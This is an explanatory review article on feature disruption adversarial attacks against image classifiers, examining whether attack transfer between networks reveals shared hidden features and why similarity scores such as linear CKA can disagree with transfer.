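# What mid-layer adversarial attacks reveal about representations shared between neural networks

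## Background: hidden layers, transferred attacks and the question of shared features

A feature disruption attack is a small change to an input, usually an image, that alters the activations of one of a neural network's hidden layers as much as possible. Security researchers developed such attacks to fool image-recognition systems that an attacker cannot inspect. An attack computed on one network sometimes also disturbs a second network with different weights and even a different design. Several researchers have taken this as a sign that the two networks learned the same features.

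### Layers, representations and features

A neural network is a chain of functions called layers. A typical layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using weights set during training, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the results to the next layer. In a network that processes images, the first layer receives the pixel values and the last produces the output, such as a score for each possible category. The layers in between are called hidden layers.

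Each number in a layer's output is the activation of one unit, or neuron. The representation of an image x at layer l is the vector of activations at that layer, written f_l(x). A layer with 500 units maps each image to a point in a 500-dimensional space.

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, define a feature as a single number computed from the input, and identify it with a direction in a layer's activation space, meaning a weighted combination of neurons. Sometimes a feature corresponds to a single neuron. In InceptionV1, an image classifier, they found neurons that respond to curved edges with a radius of about 60 pixels, each responding most strongly to a different orientation. But they also found a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, compared the images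 that most strongly activate a single unit with those that most strongly activate a random combination of units. Both sets looked equally coherent, which suggested to them that the activation space as a whole carries the meaning. Researchers therefore cannot compare two networks simply by matching neuron 12 in one with neuron 12 in the other.

### Adversarial examples and transfer

The same 2013 paper introduced the term "adversarial example". For a given image, Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest change that would make a network assign a chosen wrong label. On classifiers of handwritten digits, changes averaging about 0.06 per pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1) reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but a network classified about half of them correctly. The direction of the change matters much more than its size, and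 *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) accordingly describes the perturbations as small but intentionally worst-case.

Most later studies fix the maximum size of the change in advance and look for the most damaging change within that limit. Digital images usually store each color value of each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255. A limit of 16/255 means no value may change by more than 16, about 6% of the full range. Researchers call this an ℓ∞ limit and write it as ε. Limits of 8/255 and 4/255 are also common, and the choice considerably affects what a result can show.

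In a transferred attack, an attacker computes a perturbation using the weights of a source network and then feeds the same perturbed image to a target network. Szegedy and colleagues tried this with a pair of digit classifiers, one with 100 units in each of its two hidden layers and one with 200. Examples from the larger network fooled the smaller one 20.3% of the time, and in the other direction the figure was 6.6%. Somewhat larger random noise fooled neither. They also reported transfer between networks trained on separate halves of the data.

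An untargeted attack succeeds if the target network gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the network gives the wrong answer the attacker chose. The transfer rate is the share of perturbed inputs that meet the study's criterion, so untargeted and targeted rates of 60% are very different findings.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, argue that the usual protocol, untargeted at 16/255, overstates genuine transfer. A perturbation that large may simply damage the picture, and then many networks will fail on it whether or not they have anything in common. They recommend untargeted tests at 4/255 or targeted tests at 16/255, counting only images that every network classified correctly beforehand. (Targeted tests at 4/255 turn out to be too strict: most attacks succeed almost never.)

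Low transfer rates also need careful interpretation. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026), a study of systems that detect faked images, found that transfer depends heavily on the pairing of source and target. A target that resists attacks from one source may be fooled by attacks from another, so one failed transfer is weak evidence that the target is robust.

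### Disrupting a hidden layer

The standard attack targets the network's output. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a search for the perturbation δ that maximizes the prediction loss L(f(x + δ), y), where f(x + δ) is the network's output and y is the correct label. The loss grows as the output moves away from y.

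A feature disruption attack replaces that loss with a distance inside the network. Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2018), in *Task-generalizable Adversarial Attack based on Perceptual Metric*, use the objective in its general form:

maximize ‖f_l(x + δ) − f_l(x)‖ over δ, subject to |δ_i| ≤ ε for every pixel value i.

The procedure starts by adding a little random noise, because at δ = 0 the distance is zero and its gradient gives no direction to follow. Each step runs the perturbed image through the network as far as layer l, computes how the distance changes with each pixel value, moves each value in the direction that increases the distance, and cuts any value past the limit back to it. Naseer and colleagues repeat this up to 100 times.

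Other mid-layer attacks use different measures of disruption. *Enhancing Cross-task Black-Box Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction* (Lu, Jia and colleagues, 2019) reduces the standard deviation of a layer's activations, which makes them more uniform. *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues, 2025) minimizes the cosine similarity between the clean and perturbed representations, which turns the vector away from its original direction rather than moving it as far as possible.

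None of these objectives depends on the label y or any layer after l. An attacker can therefore compute the perturbation on unlabeled images and try it on networks built for tasks other than image classification, such as drawing boxes around objects or assigning every pixel to a region.

Naseer and colleagues attacked one middle layer of the classifier VGG-16, with a perturbation limit of 16/255. The resulting images cut the accuracy of Inception-v3, a classifier with a quite different design, from 95.3% to 5.1%. A basic iterative attack on VGG-16's output left Inception-v3 at 69.4%, and the strongest output attack in their comparison left it at 12.9%. The middle-layer attack also cut the object detector RetinaNet's mean average precision, a standard detection score out of 100, from 53.78 to 5.16. But two classifiers trained to withstand perturbations remained much more accurate, at 54.2%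 and 75.3%. These are untargeted results at the limit that Wang and colleagues distrust, and some of the damage may be general. At 8/255, however, RetinaNet's score still fell by more than half, to 22.75, so the effect does not depend entirely on the larger limit.

The two kinds of attack also appear to have different effects inside a network. Ganeshan, B.S. and Babu (2019), in *FDA*, reconstructed images from the hidden activations that perturbed images produce. After an attack on the output, the reconstruction closely resembled the one from the clean image, even though the network gave the wrong label. After their own attack, which disrupts every layer, the original content was gone. They then tested both kinds of attack on a captioning network that was initialized with the source network's weights and trained further. Its score on CIDEr, a measure of caption quality, was 103.21 on clean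 images, between 47 and 49 after output attacks, and 4.90 after feature disruption.

The captioner inherited its early layers from the source network, so the two share features by construction. Only transfer between separately trained networks can tell us whether training leads different networks to the same features. Pulfer and colleagues tested transfer both between tasks and between networks. On a small version of DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network, one disruption attack cut classification accuracy from 96.3% to 0.1% and a segmentation score from 81.4 to 11.6. This would be expected, since both tasks use the same hidden representation. When they moved perturbations between separately trained networks, transfer was rare and followed no clear pattern. Even fully retraining DINOv2 on a new task restored accuracy to 92.4% under an attack computed on the original network.

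### From transfer to shared features

The inference under examination is that two separately trained networks share certain hidden features if a perturbation built from those features in one network, without reference to any task, also disturbs the other.

Huang, Gu and colleagues (2018), in *Intermediate Level Adversarial Attack for Enhanced Transferability*, suppose that networks resemble one another in their early layers and diverge later, and that a well-chosen middle-layer attack transfers because it hits "the internal representation that is common to most models". Their method takes an existing adversarial example and strengthens its effect at a chosen layer. With a ResNet18 classifier as the source, the ordinary output attack left a DenseNet121 target at 45.8% accuracy. Strengthening the effect at the third of ResNet18's four main blocks lowered the target's accuracy to 27.4%, while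 strengthening it at the fourth lowered it only to 43.2%. Li and colleagues describe the same assumption as a motivation for this whole family of attacks. The assumption is that a network can be split into a feature extractor and a classifier, and that different networks have similar extractors.

The pattern fits the hypothesis, but it has another possible explanation. Lu and colleagues also found that attacks work best on middle layers, and they suggest this is partly because an attack can change the activations more there. Near the input, the limit on pixel changes restricts how much the activations can change, and near the output, there is little variation left to remove. If that is right, middle-layer attacks could transfer best because they disturb the source network most, regardless of what the target network has learned.

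The conclusion is also vague as it stands, since two networks can "share" features in at least five ways:

- They may arrange inputs in the same way, so that images close together in one representation are close together in the other. Scores such as linear CKA (centered kernel alignment), which runs from 0 to 1, measure this.
- They may have the same sensitivity: a change to the image that moves one representation a long way also moves the other.
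- They may have the same insensitivity, so that whatever one network ignores, the other ignores too. This does not follow from common sensitivities, because two networks can react to the same few changes and differ on everything else.
- Individual units may match, with a curve-detecting neuron in one network corresponding to a curve-detecting neuron in the other.
- They may make the same decisions, giving the same outputs for the same inputs.

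Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, point out that similar outputs can arise from different representations, and that representations which look similar can still lead to different outputs. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) gives an example in which the activations at one hidden layer of a network are multiplied by an invertible matrix A, and the next layer undoes the multiplication. The new network computes the same function as the old one, so every change to the input that fools one will fool the other. Yet their hidden representations differ, and a vector added directly to the hidden activations will usually not have the same effect on both. How a feature disruption attack affects the second network depends on A. If the attack shifts the first network's representation by a vector d, it shifts the second's by Ad, which has the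 same length as d if A is a rotation but may be much shorter or longer if A stretches some directions and squeezes others.

The evidence from a transfer experiment depends on what the researcher measures. Wrong answers from the target network show that both networks are vulnerable to the same change. Measuring the target's hidden layers gives more direct evidence that both networks are sensitive to that change. Neither measurement alone shows that the networks have matching units or that they arrange their representations of ordinary images similarly.

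The universality hypothesis is the broader claim that networks trained separately on similar data learn the same features. Olah and colleagues extend it to circuits, the groups of features and connecting weights that carry out a computation. The hypothesis remains disputed, though *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the core hypotheses of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain networks by their internal workings.

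Much of that field's ambition depends on whether networks share features, because its research is slow and becomes more valuable if findings about one network carry over to others. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to hope they will. Behavior common to many networks should depend mainly on what the networks have in common, and so should allow a simpler description than any single network does. But if small networks trained on one task can end up with circuits that have nothing in common, as *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) observes, then a large language model may contain many unrelated circuits for the same task. Olah and colleagues imagine a "periodic table of visual features" if universality holds in its strongest form. If it is mostly false, they expect that researchers would have to pick a few socially important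 models, study each from scratch, and hope that those models stop changing every year.

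## What centered kernel alignment measures, and why it can disagree with attack transfer

Linear CKA, probably the most popular score for comparing the hidden layers of two networks, measures how similarly two layers arrange a given set of images, usually ordinary ones. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) uses it to compare image classifiers when estimating how exposed they are to transferred attacks, which assumes that networks with a high score will react alike to the same perturbation. Such networks may still react differently, because an attack can change an image in ways that ordinary images never vary.

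### How the score works

Suppose two networks process the same n images. Let X be the matrix of activations at one layer of the first network, with a row for each image and a column for each unit, and let Y be the matrix for a layer of the second network. The layers may have different numbers of units. After subtracting each column's mean, so that every unit averages zero over the images, one computes

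CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖²_F / (‖XᵀX‖_F · ‖YᵀY‖_F).

Here ‖·‖_F is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Each entry of XᵀY is proportional to the covariance between a unit in the first layer and a unit in the second. The numerator sums the squares of these covariances over all pairs of units, and the denominator scales the result to lie between 0 and 1.

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) proposed the score for neural networks and gave a second way to interpret it. The n × n table XXᵀ contains the dot product of every pair of image representations, so it shows which images have similar representations in the first layer. YYᵀ does the same for the second layer. Linear CKA is the cosine of the angle between these two tables when each is written as one long vector, so it is high when the tables agree.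 It doesn't require matching the units in one network to those in the other.

The "kernel" is the function that measures the similarity of two images' representations. The linear version uses the dot product. A common alternative, the RBF kernel, decreases with distance and can give more weight to close neighbors. Kornblith and colleagues found that the two gave similar results in most of their experiments, and nearly all later work uses the linear version.

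### What the score ignores

Linear CKA stays the same if one rotates or reflects a representation, reorders its units, or multiplies all its activations by the same positive number. It generally changes under other invertible linear maps, which stretch some directions more than others.

An invertible map that the next layer undoes has no effect on which inputs fool the network, but it can lower CKA considerably. For example, if a layer has two uncorrelated units of equal variance and the map multiplies the first unit's activations by 10, linear CKA between the original and rescaled activations is only about 0.71.

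Kornblith and colleagues had two reasons for accepting this. They proved that a score that ignores every invertible linear map cannot distinguish between any two full-rank representations with at least as many units as images. Convolutional networks, the standard design for images, often have layers that large. They also argued that scale carries information, because networks trained from different random starting weights develop similar large principal components (the directions in which the activations vary most). A score that ignores scale would give these components no more weight than directions with hardly any variation.

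In their survey, Klabunde and colleagues say that a researcher should choose a measure that ignores exactly those transformations that leave two representations equivalent for the researcher's purpose. If that purpose is to predict attacks on the final output, there is a case for ignoring all invertible linear maps.

### Matching layers across random seeds

Kornblith and colleagues proposed a simple test for any similarity score. They trained ten convolutional networks of the same design on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, each from different random starting weights. For each layer of one network, they used the score to find the most similar layer in another, and counted a success if the two were at the same depth.

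Linear CKA succeeded 99.3% of the time. Linear regression, which predicts one layer's activations from the other's, succeeded 45.4% of the time. Two versions of canonical correlation analysis (CCA) did worst, at 1.4% and 10.6%. CCA finds the weighted combinations of units in each layer that correlate most strongly, then finds further combinations uncorrelated with those, and averages the correlations. SVCCA, which discards the directions with the least variance before applying CCA, reached at most 15.1%.

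The ranking does not hold for every kind of network. On Transformers trained to translate English into German, the better version of CCA identified the right layer between 87.8% and 95.3% of the time, depending on where in each layer the activations came from. Linear CKA ranged from 73.6% to 95.6%.

Two networks could also pass this test while differing a good deal, because the corresponding layer only has to score higher than the other layers. Kornblith and colleagues found that the similarity between the image networks was concentrated in the directions with the most variance. In the 64-unit layer just before the output, the shared part had about 10 dimensions, the same as the number of categories.

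### Procrustes and nearest-neighbor overlap

Other measures define similarity differently. The orthogonal Procrustes distance rotates one representation to bring it as close as possible to the other, and reports the distance that remains:

min ‖XQ − Y‖_F over all rotations and reflections Q.

Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, use Procrustes alongside CKA and nearest-neighbor overlap. To measure overlap, they list each image's 10 nearest neighbors in each representation, divide the number of images on both lists by the number on at least one, and average over all images. If the two lists share five images, the overlap is 5/15, or 0.33. CKA and Procrustes mostly reflect the overall layout of the images, while neighbor overlap depends on which images are closest to each other.

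The choice of measure can change the conclusion. *Grounding Representation Similarity Through Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) points out that widely used measures disagree even on whether networks that differ only in their random starting weights learn similar representations. *Beyond Activation Alignment* (Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani, 2026) repeated the layer-matching test with eight layers of a small convolutional network. Linear CKA matched layers correctly 94.4% of the time, Procrustes 66.0% and CCA 12.5%, the same as guessing.

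### Documented faults

Linear CKA gives most weight to the directions with the most variance. Written in terms of principal components, it is

CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢλ′ⱼ⟨uᵢ, u′ⱼ⟩² / (√Σᵢλᵢ² · √Σⱼλ′ⱼ²),

where λᵢ is proportional to the variance of component i in the first layer, uᵢ is a unit vector giving each image's position along that component, and the primed symbols refer to the second layer. When two layers are identical, a component with a tenth of the variance of another contributes only a hundredth as much to the score. Ding and colleagues, as Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) report in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, found that one can delete low-variance components without CKA registering much difference, even when the deletion makes a classifier trained on those activations significantly less accurate.

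A few unusual images can also dominate the result. Davari and colleagues took a representation and a copy of it in which a group of images had moved a distance c in one direction. They proved that as c grows, linear CKA between the original and the copy approaches

[ρ / (1 − ρ)] · [‖m‖² / E‖x‖²] · √d,

where ρ is the group's share of the images, m is the group's original mean, E‖x‖² is the average squared length of all the representations, and d estimates how many dimensions the activations effectively fill. For a single image of typical length among 10,000, with d = 100, the limit is about 0.001. The other 9,999 images have not moved relative to one another at all.

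Such a shift may not affect the network. If the next layer's weights are perpendicular to the shift, the output stays exactly the same. Davari and colleagues also showed that moving a whole class of images away from the rest can lower CKA even when the same linear classifier still separates them with the same margin. CKA can also be misleadingly high. Davari and colleagues cite earlier work that traced high CKA between the later layers of large networks to a few dominant images with similar characteristics.

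Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, identified a different problem. Two photographs with similar pixels will usually have similar representations in the early layers of almost any network, even an untrained one. Using 20 CIFAR-10 images, the researchers compared the first layers of two image classifiers whose weights they had scrambled with random noise, and got a CKA of 0.99. A network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, had a CKA of only 0.95 with a version of itself further trained on CIFAR-10.

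Their correction uses linear regression to estimate how much of each layer's similarity table follows from similarity between the pixels, and subtracts that part before computing CKA. After the correction, the random pair scored 0.43 and the trained pair scored 0.72. In a larger test, they compared the ImageNet network with 50 networks trained on CIFAR-10 from scratch. In the third and fourth of eight blocks of layers, the corrected score distinguished all 50 trained pairs from random ones, while ordinary CKA distinguished none. Neither score distinguished trained pairs from random ones in the last four blocks.

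CKA also depends on the number of images. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that linear CKA was stable with 10,000 images, while an RBF version that emphasizes close neighbors needed 30,000. Several researchers have proposed fixes to CKA, most recently *Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment* (2025), which assumes that the data lie on a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the full space. But these fixes still compare activations on a chosen set of images, which is not what attack transfer depends on.

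### How a small perturbation moves a hidden layer

Let f(x) be the representation of image x at some layer. The Jacobian J of that layer at x is the matrix of its partial derivatives, with a row for each unit and a column for each pixel value. For a small perturbation δ,

f(x + δ) − f(x) ≈ Jδ.

The disruption is therefore about ‖Jδ‖, the length of the resulting shift.

The singular value decomposition of J gives a set of perpendicular directions in image space, v₁, v₂ and so on (the right singular vectors), and a gain for each, σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …. A step of length ε along vᵢ moves the layer's activations by εσᵢ. The perturbation of a given Euclidean (L2) length that disrupts the layer most points along v₁.

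A feature disruption attack finds this direction without computing J in full. The gradient of ‖Jδ‖² is 2JᵀJδ, so each step along the gradient increases the v₁ component of δ by a larger factor than any other component. After enough steps with the length of δ held fixed, δ points mostly along v₁.

An ℓ∞ limit leads to a different optimal direction. Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, compute this direction as a (p, q)-singular vector, a generalization of the singular vector in which p is the norm that limits the perturbation and q is the norm that measures the disruption. They looked for a single perturbation that would work on many images. Using hidden-layer Jacobians from only 64 images, they constructed perturbations that changed the classifier's answer on more than 60% of 50,000 images. These perturbations also worked on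 other networks. *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack* (2024) adds a limit on how many pixels the perturbation may change.

Now let A be the source network and B the target. An attacker who can see only A's weights chooses a step of length ε along v₁ᴬ, the direction to which A is most sensitive. B's layer then moves by about ε‖J_B v₁ᴬ‖, and

‖J_B v₁ᴬ‖² = Σᵢ (σᵢᴮ)² ⟨vᵢᴮ, v₁ᴬ⟩².

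The perturbation transfers well if A's most sensitive direction overlaps with directions in which B also has high gains, even if A's and B's most sensitive directions differ.

Both this formula and the one for CKA add up squared overlaps between directions and weight them by size. In CKA, each u has one entry per image and describes how a set of images is spread out, whereas in the transfer formula, each v has one entry per pixel value and describes how a layer reacts when a single image changes. Knowing X is not enough to work out J. The shifts that Davari and colleagues studied show this. As Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani note, adding a constant to a group of representations can change CKA drastically, but the Jacobians stay the same because the derivative of a constant is zero.

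The formula is an approximation that gets worse as perturbations grow. At a limit of 16/255, a network may respond quite differently from what its Jacobian at the original image predicts.

### Three small networks: an illustration

The following example is artificial. The inputs have four coordinates. The data are the four points where x₁ and x₂ are each 1 or −1, while x₃ and x₄ are always 0. Three networks have a layer with two units:

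- A computes (x₁, 10x₃).
- B computes (x₂, 10x₃).
- C computes (x₁, 10x₄).

The second unit of every network is 0 on all four data points, so A and C have identical activations and a CKA of 1. A's first unit varies with x₁ and B's with x₂. Because x₁ and x₂ are uncorrelated over these points, A and B have a CKA of 0.

A's Jacobian has a gain of 10 along x₃ and 1 along x₁, so the strongest attack on A is a step along x₃. A step of 0.1 in that direction moves A's representation by 1.

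| Pair | Linear CKA on the data | Shift in A | Shift in the other network |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A and C | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The attack transfers perfectly between the networks with a CKA of 0, but not at all between A and C, which have a CKA of 1. Procrustes distance, CCA and neighbor overlap would also show no difference between A and C, because the two networks produce exactly the same activations on all four points. More generally, activations recorded on a fixed set of inputs cannot show that two networks are insensitive to the same changes.

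More varied data would only partly help. If x₃ and x₄ also took the values 0.1 and −0.1, in every combination with the other coordinates, CKA would be 0.5 for both pairs. That value would no longer be misleading about A and C, but we still could not use it to identify which pair shares the vulnerability.

### From transferred attacks to matching features

Even if CKA cannot predict transfer in general, transfer might reveal shared features directly. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) developed a theory of when it does in *Uncovering the Connections Between Adversarial Transferability and Knowledge Transferability*. They wanted to know whether a network trained on one task would be useful for another. To adapt the network, they kept its weights fixed and trained one affine layer (a linear map plus a constant) on top of it. The old network is useful if an affine map can turn its features into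 those the new task needs. This defines shared features precisely, but more permissively than CKA does, because it allows any linear map and not just rotation and uniform scaling.

They describe transfer with two numbers between 0 and 1. The first, α₁, is the disruption that an attack computed on network A causes in network B, divided by the disruption from the strongest attack computed on B. For small perturbations measured by Euclidean distance, this is ‖J_B v₁ᴬ‖ / σ₁ᴮ, averaged over the data. In the example above, it is 1 from A to B and 0 from A to C. The second, α₂, compares how the resulting shifts in the two networks change direction from image to image. It is high when they change in similar ways.

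Liang and colleagues then ask how closely an affine map can make one network's Jacobians match the other's. They prove that the smallest achievable difference, averaged over the data, equals

‖J‖ · √(1 − s),

where ‖J‖ is the overall size of the Jacobians to be matched and s lies between 0 and 1. The quantity s combines the size and direction of the transferred effect for every singular vector of the source network, and the match is perfect when s = 1. A standard attack tests only the top singular vector. That direction has the largest gain, but if many others have gains nearly as large, most of s remains unmeasured.

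Under another theorem, two networks with similar Jacobians should also compute similar functions, and vice versa. The theorem requires the difference between the networks to be smooth, and it compares Jacobians and functions on slightly different data distributions. Of the three small networks, A and C agree exactly on the four data points although their Jacobians differ greatly. The theorem still holds because it allows the data to shift slightly, which can move x₃ and x₄ away from 0 and make the outputs of A and C differ.

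In the opposite case, A and B, an affine map can match B's Jacobian to A's to within about 10%, but no affine map of B's activations predicts anything about A's on the four data points. The unmatched 10% contains the only direction in which A's activations vary on the data. The theorem limits the absolute size of the error, and here an error that is small compared with the Jacobian is as large as all the variation in the data. Strong transfer is therefore evidence of shared sensitivity, but it does not guarantee that two networks arrange ordinary images similarly.

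The experiments support a connection, with some gaps. Liang and colleagues trained five kinds of network on CIFAR-10 and adapted each to STL10, another image-classification task. They also trained a ResNet18 directly on STL10, computed attacks on it, and tested those attacks on the five CIFAR-10 networks.

| Network | Accuracy after adaptation | α₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 28.3% | 0.346 |
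| LeNet | 45.7% | 0.324 |
| AlexNet | 55.1% | 0.337 |
| ResNet18 | 76.6% | 0.538 |
| ResNet50 | 77.9% | 0.614 |

The two ResNets stand out on both measures, but α₁ does not separate the other three networks, whose accuracies differ by almost 27 points. The attacks also came from a ResNet, so similar architecture may explain some of the ResNets' high α₁. In a second experiment, with four language classifiers adapted to judging film reviews, the networks had the same order by α₁ as by accuracy. From the highest-ranked network to the lowest, α₁ fell from 0.743 to 0.028 and accuracy fell from 89.3% to 84.1%.

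### Sensitivity in trained networks

The small example shows that similar arrangement and similar sensitivity do not always occur together. How often one occurs without the other in real networks has to be measured.

Berardino, Ballé and colleagues (2017), in *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations*, compared models of human vision by computing the image changes to which each was most and least sensitive. The models all fitted a database of human image-quality ratings equally well, but the computed distortions were quite different, as Feather, Lipshutz and colleagues (2024) recount in *Discriminating image representations with principal distortions*.

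Feather and colleagues extended this approach to larger groups of networks. For a given image, they search for two distortions whose relative effects differ as much as possible from network to network. They compared AlexNet and ResNet50, two image classifiers trained on ImageNet. Over 100 images, AlexNet was consistently more sensitive to changes in textured, high-contrast areas, and ResNet50 to changes in smooth ones. The same pattern appeared with three copies of each network trained from different random weights.

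They then added versions of both networks that were adversarially trained, or trained on perturbed images to make them more resistant. The networks now divided by training method rather than architecture. Most layers of the standard networks were more sensitive to what looked like unstructured noise, while most layers of the adversarially trained ones were more sensitive to smooth changes in color or to shading around edges. This may help explain why the adversarially trained classifiers in Naseer and colleagues' experiments were so much more resistant to an attack computed on a standard one. But Feather and colleagues chose the distortions that separate the networks most. Their results show that the differences exist, but not how much the networks' sensitivities overlap on average.

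Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani come closer to measuring that. They average JᵀJ over 1,024 images, restricted to a chosen set of directions in image space, and compare the resulting matrices between layers. In their layer-matching test with networks of the same design, this score correctly matched 93.8% of layers when the directions were 768 principal components of the images, and 85.1% when they were 768 random directions. CKA matched 94.4%, so the two kinds of similarity seem to identify corresponding layers about equally well in such networks, and CKA and transfer would probably be correlated there.

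However, part of that success comes from overall gain. Some layers react more strongly than others to every perturbation, and this alone helps to identify them. When Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani removed the overall gain and compared only how layers divided their sensitivity among directions, accuracy fell to 78.1% with the principal components and 55.7% with the random directions. Transfer depends heavily on whether the sensitive directions line up, so these lower figures are a more relevant comparison with CKA's 94.4%.

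## Measuring disruption layer by layer inside the target network

Most transfer experiments record only whether the target network gives a wrong answer. *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues, 2020) also measured how perturbations changed the target's hidden layers. Attacking a well-chosen middle layer of the source made features throughout the target resemble those of the class the attacker had chosen. Attacks on the source's output had this effect mainly in the source's own last layers. VGG19 was an exception among the source networks, and its failure limits what one can infer from the successes.

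### From distance to class probability

Inkawhich and colleagues compared VGG19, DenseNet121 and ResNet50, three ImageNet classifiers with different designs. They picked 10 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes at random, including "goose", "hippo" and "cannon". For each of these classes and each layer studied, they trained a small auxiliary classifier with two hidden layers of 200 units. It takes the layer's activations f_l(x) for an image x and estimates p(c | f_l(x)), the probability that the image belongs to class c.

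The attacks are targeted, and c is the wrong class that the attacker has chosen. The disruption at layer l is

p(c | f_l(x + δ)) − p(c | f_l(x)),

the rise in the estimated probability of the chosen class. One can compute it in either network, using auxiliary classifiers trained on that network's own activations.

The distance a representation moves, ‖f_l(x + δ) − f_l(x)‖, can differ greatly from the disruption. A perturbation that moves the representation far in a direction unrelated to hippos will have a disruption toward "hippo" of about zero, while a short move across the auxiliary classifier's boundary can give a disruption close to 1. The probability also has the advantage of being comparable between networks whose activations differ in scale and number of units.

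High disruption at the attacked layer of the source network is expected, because the attack works directly against the auxiliary classifier there. The attack doesn't use the target's auxiliary classifiers to compute the perturbation, so the target's curve is more informative.

### Which layers transfer best

The most successful version of the attack maximizes

p(c | f_l(x + δ)) + η‖f_l(x + δ) − f_l(x)‖ / ‖f_l(x)‖

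at a single layer of the source, where η is a small weight. The first term makes the features resemble those of the chosen class, and the second moves them away from where they started. Because the first term uses class labels, this is not a pure feature disruption attack, but it does bypass the source's own later layers. For comparison, Inkawhich and colleagues ran a standard iterative attack on the source's output. All targeted attacks had a limit of 16/255, and the researchers counted only images that both networks had classified correctly.

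The best layer to attack was about three-quarters of the way through each source network, and it was the same for every target. Attacks on that layer of DenseNet121 made the other networks predict the attacker's chosen class 34% of the time on average. The average was 18% when ResNet50 was the source and 2.3% when VGG19 was.

In a larger test, Inkawhich and colleagues used all 1,000 classes and left out VGG19 as a source. The table gives the share of images that the target network misclassified, followed by the share it assigned to the chosen class.

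| Source and target | Output attack | Middle-layer attack |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 to ResNet50 | 45.5% / 2.2% | 81.7% / 30.9% |
| DenseNet121 to VGG19 | 48.6% / 1.4% | 81.2% / 29.0% |
| ResNet50 to DenseNet121 | 44.3% / 2.9% | 82.6% / 24.3% |
| ResNet50 to VGG19 | 46.7% / 1.3% | 78.9% / 15.9% |

Without the distance term, the success rate of attacks transferred from DenseNet121 to ResNet50 was 18.1% instead of 30.9%, so moving the features far from their starting point helps even when the attack targets a particular class.

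In untargeted attacks on VGG19 at 8/255, the best middle-layer attacks caused errors on 79% of images on average, 27 points more than the best output attack. With DenseNet121 as the source, the best attack, by a small margin, used only the distance term, which makes it a feature disruption attack in the strict sense.

### Disruption curves in the two networks

Inkawhich and colleagues plotted disruption against depth for each pair of networks. The output attack caused its largest disruption in the source's last layers, but not necessarily in the target's. Attacks on the best middle layers of DenseNet121 and ResNet50 caused high disruption throughout both networks, peaking at about 80 percentage points in the target.

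The effect of attacks on the earliest layers faded with depth. The attacks still caused many errors, which suggests that the change grew as it passed through the network without favoring the chosen class.

A follow-up, *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy to Improve Standard and Strict Blackbox Attack Transferability* (Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues, 2020), repeated the measurement with 5,000 perturbed images for each attack. The output attack again disrupted only the last few layers of the source and caused very little disruption anywhere in the target.

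The same output attack made the target misclassify about 45% of the images, so the features in at least its later layers must have moved considerably, though not toward the chosen class. The curves don't show how far the features moved in other directions, and neither paper plots that distance for the target network.

The curves also show why the middle-layer attack often fails. In both networks, the disruption drops sharply in the last few layers. Features halfway through a network can indicate the chosen class with near certainty and still lead to a different answer. To correct this, Inkawhich and colleagues attacked up to five layers at once and added the source network's output loss to the objective. The results below use ResNet50 as the source and DenseNet121 as the target, with 75,000 attempts per attack.

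| Attack | Any error | Chosen class |
|---|---|---|
| Output only | 44.7% | 3.0% |
| One middle layer | 90.3% | 19.4% |
| Five layers | 94.2% | 38.6% |
| One middle layer and output | 84.4% | 40.3% |
| Five layers and output | 90.9% | 57.9% |

Adding an earlier layer of the source network to the attack increased disruption in the target's earlier layers, and adding a later one increased it in the later layers. This correspondence would have no obvious explanation if the two networks had arrived at the same classes through unrelated sequences of features.

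### Why VGG19 was a poor source

When VGG19 was the source, disruption in the other networks peaked at about 40 percentage points, half the peak for the other two sources. Inkawhich and colleagues suggest that attacks from VGG19 so rarely produced the chosen class because changing its middle features does not change the other networks' features enough.

The failure occurs in only one direction. Perturbations computed on DenseNet121 made VGG19 predict the chosen class 29.0% of the time, so VGG19 is sensitive to changes that affect DenseNet121. A similarity score such as linear CKA cannot explain this difference because it has the same value whichever network comes first. The Jacobians from the previous section can, because VGG19's most sensitive directions may have little effect on DenseNet121 even if DenseNet121's have a large effect on VGG19.

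Inkawhich and colleagues also found that VGG19 separates classes less clearly than the other two. They counted how many small attack steps it took to make an auxiliary classifier 99.9% confident in another class, and subtracted the number needed to reach the same confidence in the image's own class. The difference was much smaller in VGG19. An attack may therefore make VGG19's auxiliary classifier predict another class with a change that has little effect on a network with better-separated classes.

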